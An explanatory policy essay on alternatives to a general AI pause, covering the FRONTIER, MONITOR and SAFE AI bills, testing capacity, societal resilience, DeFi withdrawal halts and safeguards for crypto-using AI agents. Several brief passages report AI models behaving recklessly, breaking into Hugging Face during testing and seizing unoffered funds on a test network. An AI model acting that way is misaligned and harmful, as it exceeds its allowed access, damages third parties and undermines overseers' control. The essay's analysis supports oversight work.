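A general pause is hard to carry out largely because it is so broad. An AI pause needs rival countries to agree, and a DeFi pause needs someone to stop contracts that nobody controls. A narrower limit might cover one model, a sudden rush of withdrawals or an AI agent's wallet, so far fewer people would have to obey it, but it would also leave a lot of risky activity unrestricted.

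### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI, none of which has become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least strict. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties, as Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It covers catastrophic risk, which the July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more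 than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would receive reports of incidents such as stolen model weights or loss of control. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, according to Trahan's office in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

Trahan's revised version, published in November, also covers risks from recursive self-improvement and leaves states free to pass stronger laws. It still has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

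Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a licence for each advanced model before releasing it. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would require the models it covers to meet government safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs's office says the draft would also include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

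| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in July, revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Draft text released on 2 December |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What developers need before release | No general approval | A licence for the model | A model that meets government standards |
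| Main gap | No binding federal standards | In-house use before release | Most measures start after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues point out would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

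### How an approval rule could fail

An approval rule needs testers who can keep up with the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the requirement in a different framework would have little force until CAISI had enough staff and tools to assess every frontier release.

Suppose five laboratories each submit six models a year, and the agency has two teams that each take six weeks to review a model. The teams can review about 17 of the 30. If the law lets a company release a model once a deadline passes, the other 13 reach the public without a review. If companies have to wait, the staff shortage delays those releases, in effect imposing a pause that nobody voted for. The agency could also cut each review to three and a half weeks and accept that it will miss more problems.

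Private testers could add capacity, but hardly any exist. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says the government should do the testing until a healthy private market develops. A private tester would also have only about five large customers, so it would have good reason not to upset any of them. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, which might help create the market that the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on.

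Even well-staffed testers can miss problems, as Anthropic's did when their pre-release checks failed to reveal how recklessly Mythos 5 would behave. Approval before release can also come too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, and a release licence would not have covered those tests. The SAFE AI Act would also require its evaluators to approve a model before in-house use, but someone would still have to run the dangerous tests safely. The Act's liability rule fits the incident better, because Hugging Face could have claimed for the damage. But liability gives a company less reason to be careful when the possible damage far exceeds what it could pay.

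The power to block a model matters most when the tests have failed. In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department had no law written for this purpose, so it used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Rep. Lieu's office recalled the shutdown when it announced a bill that would require a guaranteed means of shutting down AI systems. A dedicated law could give companies a proper way to appeal, but a badly written one could make things worse. Hashim says a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October would arguably have made it harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

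People also disagree about whether a federal law should override state ones. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that it must, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. But state laws could help keep the option of a pause open. In November a report commissioned by California's governor proposed that the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement and issue emergency shutdown orders. A federal law that overrode state laws could prevent California from adopting these powers.

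### Preparing society instead of stopping AI

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology does. They therefore call for institutional reform instead, and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

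Resilience means that hospitals, banks, utilities and software companies can withstand an attack or an accident and recover from it. One example is the early move to post-quantum cryptography. Once a bank has replaced vulnerable encryption, it is protected against that weakness whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or one downloaded years ago. This protection doesn't require any AI company to pause, and it still works if a rival refuses to cooperate.

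Resilience is difficult to achieve because so many people have to do the work. If organisations change slowly, they will also be slow to adopt defences, while a swarm of agents can attack without waiting for any institution to reform. Resilience also assumes that someone is still in control to carry out the recovery. It is a strong answer to cyberattacks and fraud, but a much weaker one to the permanent loss of control that Carlsmith and Christiano fear.

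### Licences and safeguards in DeFi

Exchanges and wallet firms would enforce Hilary Allen's proposed licence by turning away unlicensed products, which would stop many careless or fraudulent products from finding customers.

Licensing would work less well for protocols that already exist. A contract with no owner has nobody to apply for a licence, and refusing one to a large lending protocol could start the same rush to withdraw as an order to stop using it. As under a moratorium, developers would also need a way to publish urgent repairs. A regulator could license the development team instead of each version of the code, but it would have to trust the team's judgement about what counts as urgent.

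Fletcher and colleagues would put the safeguards in the software. Publishing the code isn't enough, as their example of Forsage shows. Anyone could read its contracts, yet investors did not realise that the code paid earlier members with later members' money. An independent reviewer who checked the code before launch could have told them.

A customer check could be built into a lending contract. An approved firm would examine a user's passport and record its approval against the user's wallet address, and the contract would accept deposits only from addresses with that record. People whose bank had failed could still take part if they had a passport. But anyone could copy the code and publish a version without the check. That version would start with no money in it, and exchanges could refuse to deal with it. Most ordinary users would probably stay with the original for those reasons, while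 the people the check was meant to exclude would have the most reason to switch.

### An automatic halt, step by step

Stock exchanges have had automatic trading halts, usually triggered when prices fall too far, since shortly after the 1987 crash. A DeFi protocol can do something similar when too much money leaves too quickly. In 2023, developers proposed ERC-7265, a common design for this on Ethereum.

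Suppose a protocol holds $100 million and allows net withdrawals of up to $10 million in any hour. Five people, called guardians, hold keys, and any three of them can act together.

1. The contract keeps a running total for the past hour. So far, ordinary users have taken out $1 million more than they have put in.
2. A thief finds a flaw, withdraws $4 million of other people's money and then another $4 million. The total is now $9 million.
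3. The thief asks for $4 million more. This would bring the total to $13 million, so the contract refuses and stops all withdrawals for 24 hours.
4. Monitoring software alerts the guardians, who have a day to work out whether they are looking at a theft or a lot of nervous customers.
5. If it is a false alarm, three guardians sign a transaction to reopen withdrawals. If it is a theft, they extend the halt, to a maximum of seven days, while developers publish a repair.
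6. If the guardians do nothing, withdrawals reopen automatically when the 24 hours are over.

The thief gets away with $8 million instead of $100 million. A more careful thief would stay just below the limit and could empty the protocol in about ten hours if nobody noticed. A second limit of, say, $20 million a day would make that much harder.

A limit on withdrawals can contain losses from stolen keys, operational failures and flaws in code, without the contract having to identify the cause. This is an advantage because stolen keys and operational failures cause much larger losses than flaws in code. The limit fails if a stolen key also lets the thief raise it, so any change to the limit should take effect only after a delay.

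The halt can also hurt honest users. If bad news makes some of them withdraw $10 million in an hour, everyone else is stuck, so users who expect a halt have a reason to withdraw early. In January 2016, a new rule in China closed the stock market for the day after a 7% fall. This happened twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators dropped the rule that night. Many observers thought investors had sold faster to get out before the halt. Someone with $10 million in the DeFi protocol could also trigger its halt on purpose by withdrawing the money.

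A halt on all withdrawals would also stop keepers from taking loan collateral just when prices were falling. If the developer exempted keepers, a thief could forge a price, make healthy loans look risky and take the collateral through the exemption.

The guardians have a new power to decide when thousands of people can withdraw their money, and they could withdraw their own before extending a halt. A thief with three of their keys could keep the protocol closed and demand a ransom. The design above limits the damage, because guardians can delay withdrawals but never redirect them, and no halt can last longer than a week. The guardians would still have this power, and courts could use it too. The judges who ruled for Tornado Cash's users relied on the fact that nobody could control its contracts, and that argument would be hard to make for a protocol with guardians.

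### Safeguards for agents with wallets

Marino and Juels suggest that researchers develop three safeguards for AI agents that use cryptocurrency: tests before deployment, shut-off functions in the contracts that agents publish, and systems that detect agents' transactions. All three need more research before regulators could impose them.

Developers already do some of the testing. Evaluations of whether a model could copy itself have included setting up a Bitcoin wallet. Marino and Juels would go further and treat access to crypto as a dangerous capability in itself. But a simple test of ability will soon be of little use to developers if almost every capable agent passes. A more useful test would give an agent an ordinary task and some obstacles on a test network, and check whether it tries to get money that nobody offered it. OpenAI's model did this by accident on the Sepolia test network.

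These tests would bind companies that train models or sell agents, but not someone who downloads a model and connects it to a wallet at home. An agent that passed the tests could also later write its own tools for using a blockchain.

A shut-off function has to be in a contract from the beginning. In the pyramid scheme described earlier, stopping deposits after 200 members would have meant that 110 people lost money instead of 550. The agent's operator could enforce the requirement by using a wallet that can't publish a contract without a shut-off function, and could keep the shut-off key out of the agent's reach. An agent that could get hold of another wallet would get around this restriction. The function also wouldn't return money that the contract had already paid out, and it would give whoever held the key the same power over honest users as a guardian has.

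Detection could find agents whose owners ignored the other rules. Banks' fraud systems look for unusual payment patterns, and Marino and Juels want researchers to adapt such systems to agents' behaviour on blockchains. False alarms would be a problem. Suppose harmful agents control 1,000 of a million active addresses, and a detector catches 95% of those addresses but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 harmful addresses and 9,990 others, so fewer than one alert in eleven would be right. An exchange could reasonably question the flagged customers, but automatically freezing all their money would be hard to defend.

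### Are these measures too slow or too weak?

People who want a pause can object that laws like these will take effect after the danger has arrived. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, the compute needed for a given result would fall almost fivefold during those 18 months. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated before then. The same delay is tolerable for someone who shares Erdil's median date of 2040.

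In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that some AI safety advocates have given up on legislation for this reason. The three writers disagree, and think the states offer the best chance of quick action. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work on the state report's recommendations in January. There is some evidence that Congress can move quickly too. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

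The slowness of narrower limits is a poor argument for a general pause, because Sanders's pause also needs an act of Congress. A better comparison for the pause is the SAFE AI Act's emergency orders, which the Commerce Secretary could use almost immediately after the bill passed. Campaigners could reasonably ask Congress to pass the emergency powers first.

The complaint that such limits are too weak is harder to answer. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding standards set by government. The coalition called this a minimum, which the SAFE AI Act meets but the FRONTIER Act doesn't. A stricter critic could say that even the SAFE AI Act would judge models mostly one at a time, so companies could reach superintelligence through a series of approved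 steps. Only the draft's limits on the growth of capabilities would really address this, but officials would have to choose to use them, and the limits would bind only developers within reach of American law.

Those limits would make a later pause much easier, because officials could tighten an existing limit until growth stopped. Evaluators inside the companies would help check that it had stopped. A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, could help a government decide when to act. It would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems are developing their successors, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. A licence for release would help less, because it would not by itself show officials what a company was training. Resilience would reduce the harm if a pause failed and a less careful developer got ahead, though it would not help anyone to stop.

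Licences would let regulators identify who runs each DeFi protocol, and they could send orders to its guardians. Developers who objected to this could publish contracts without guardians. Regulators would then have to rely on exchanges and wallet firms to steer customers away. If customers stayed, the protocol would be harder to pause than before.
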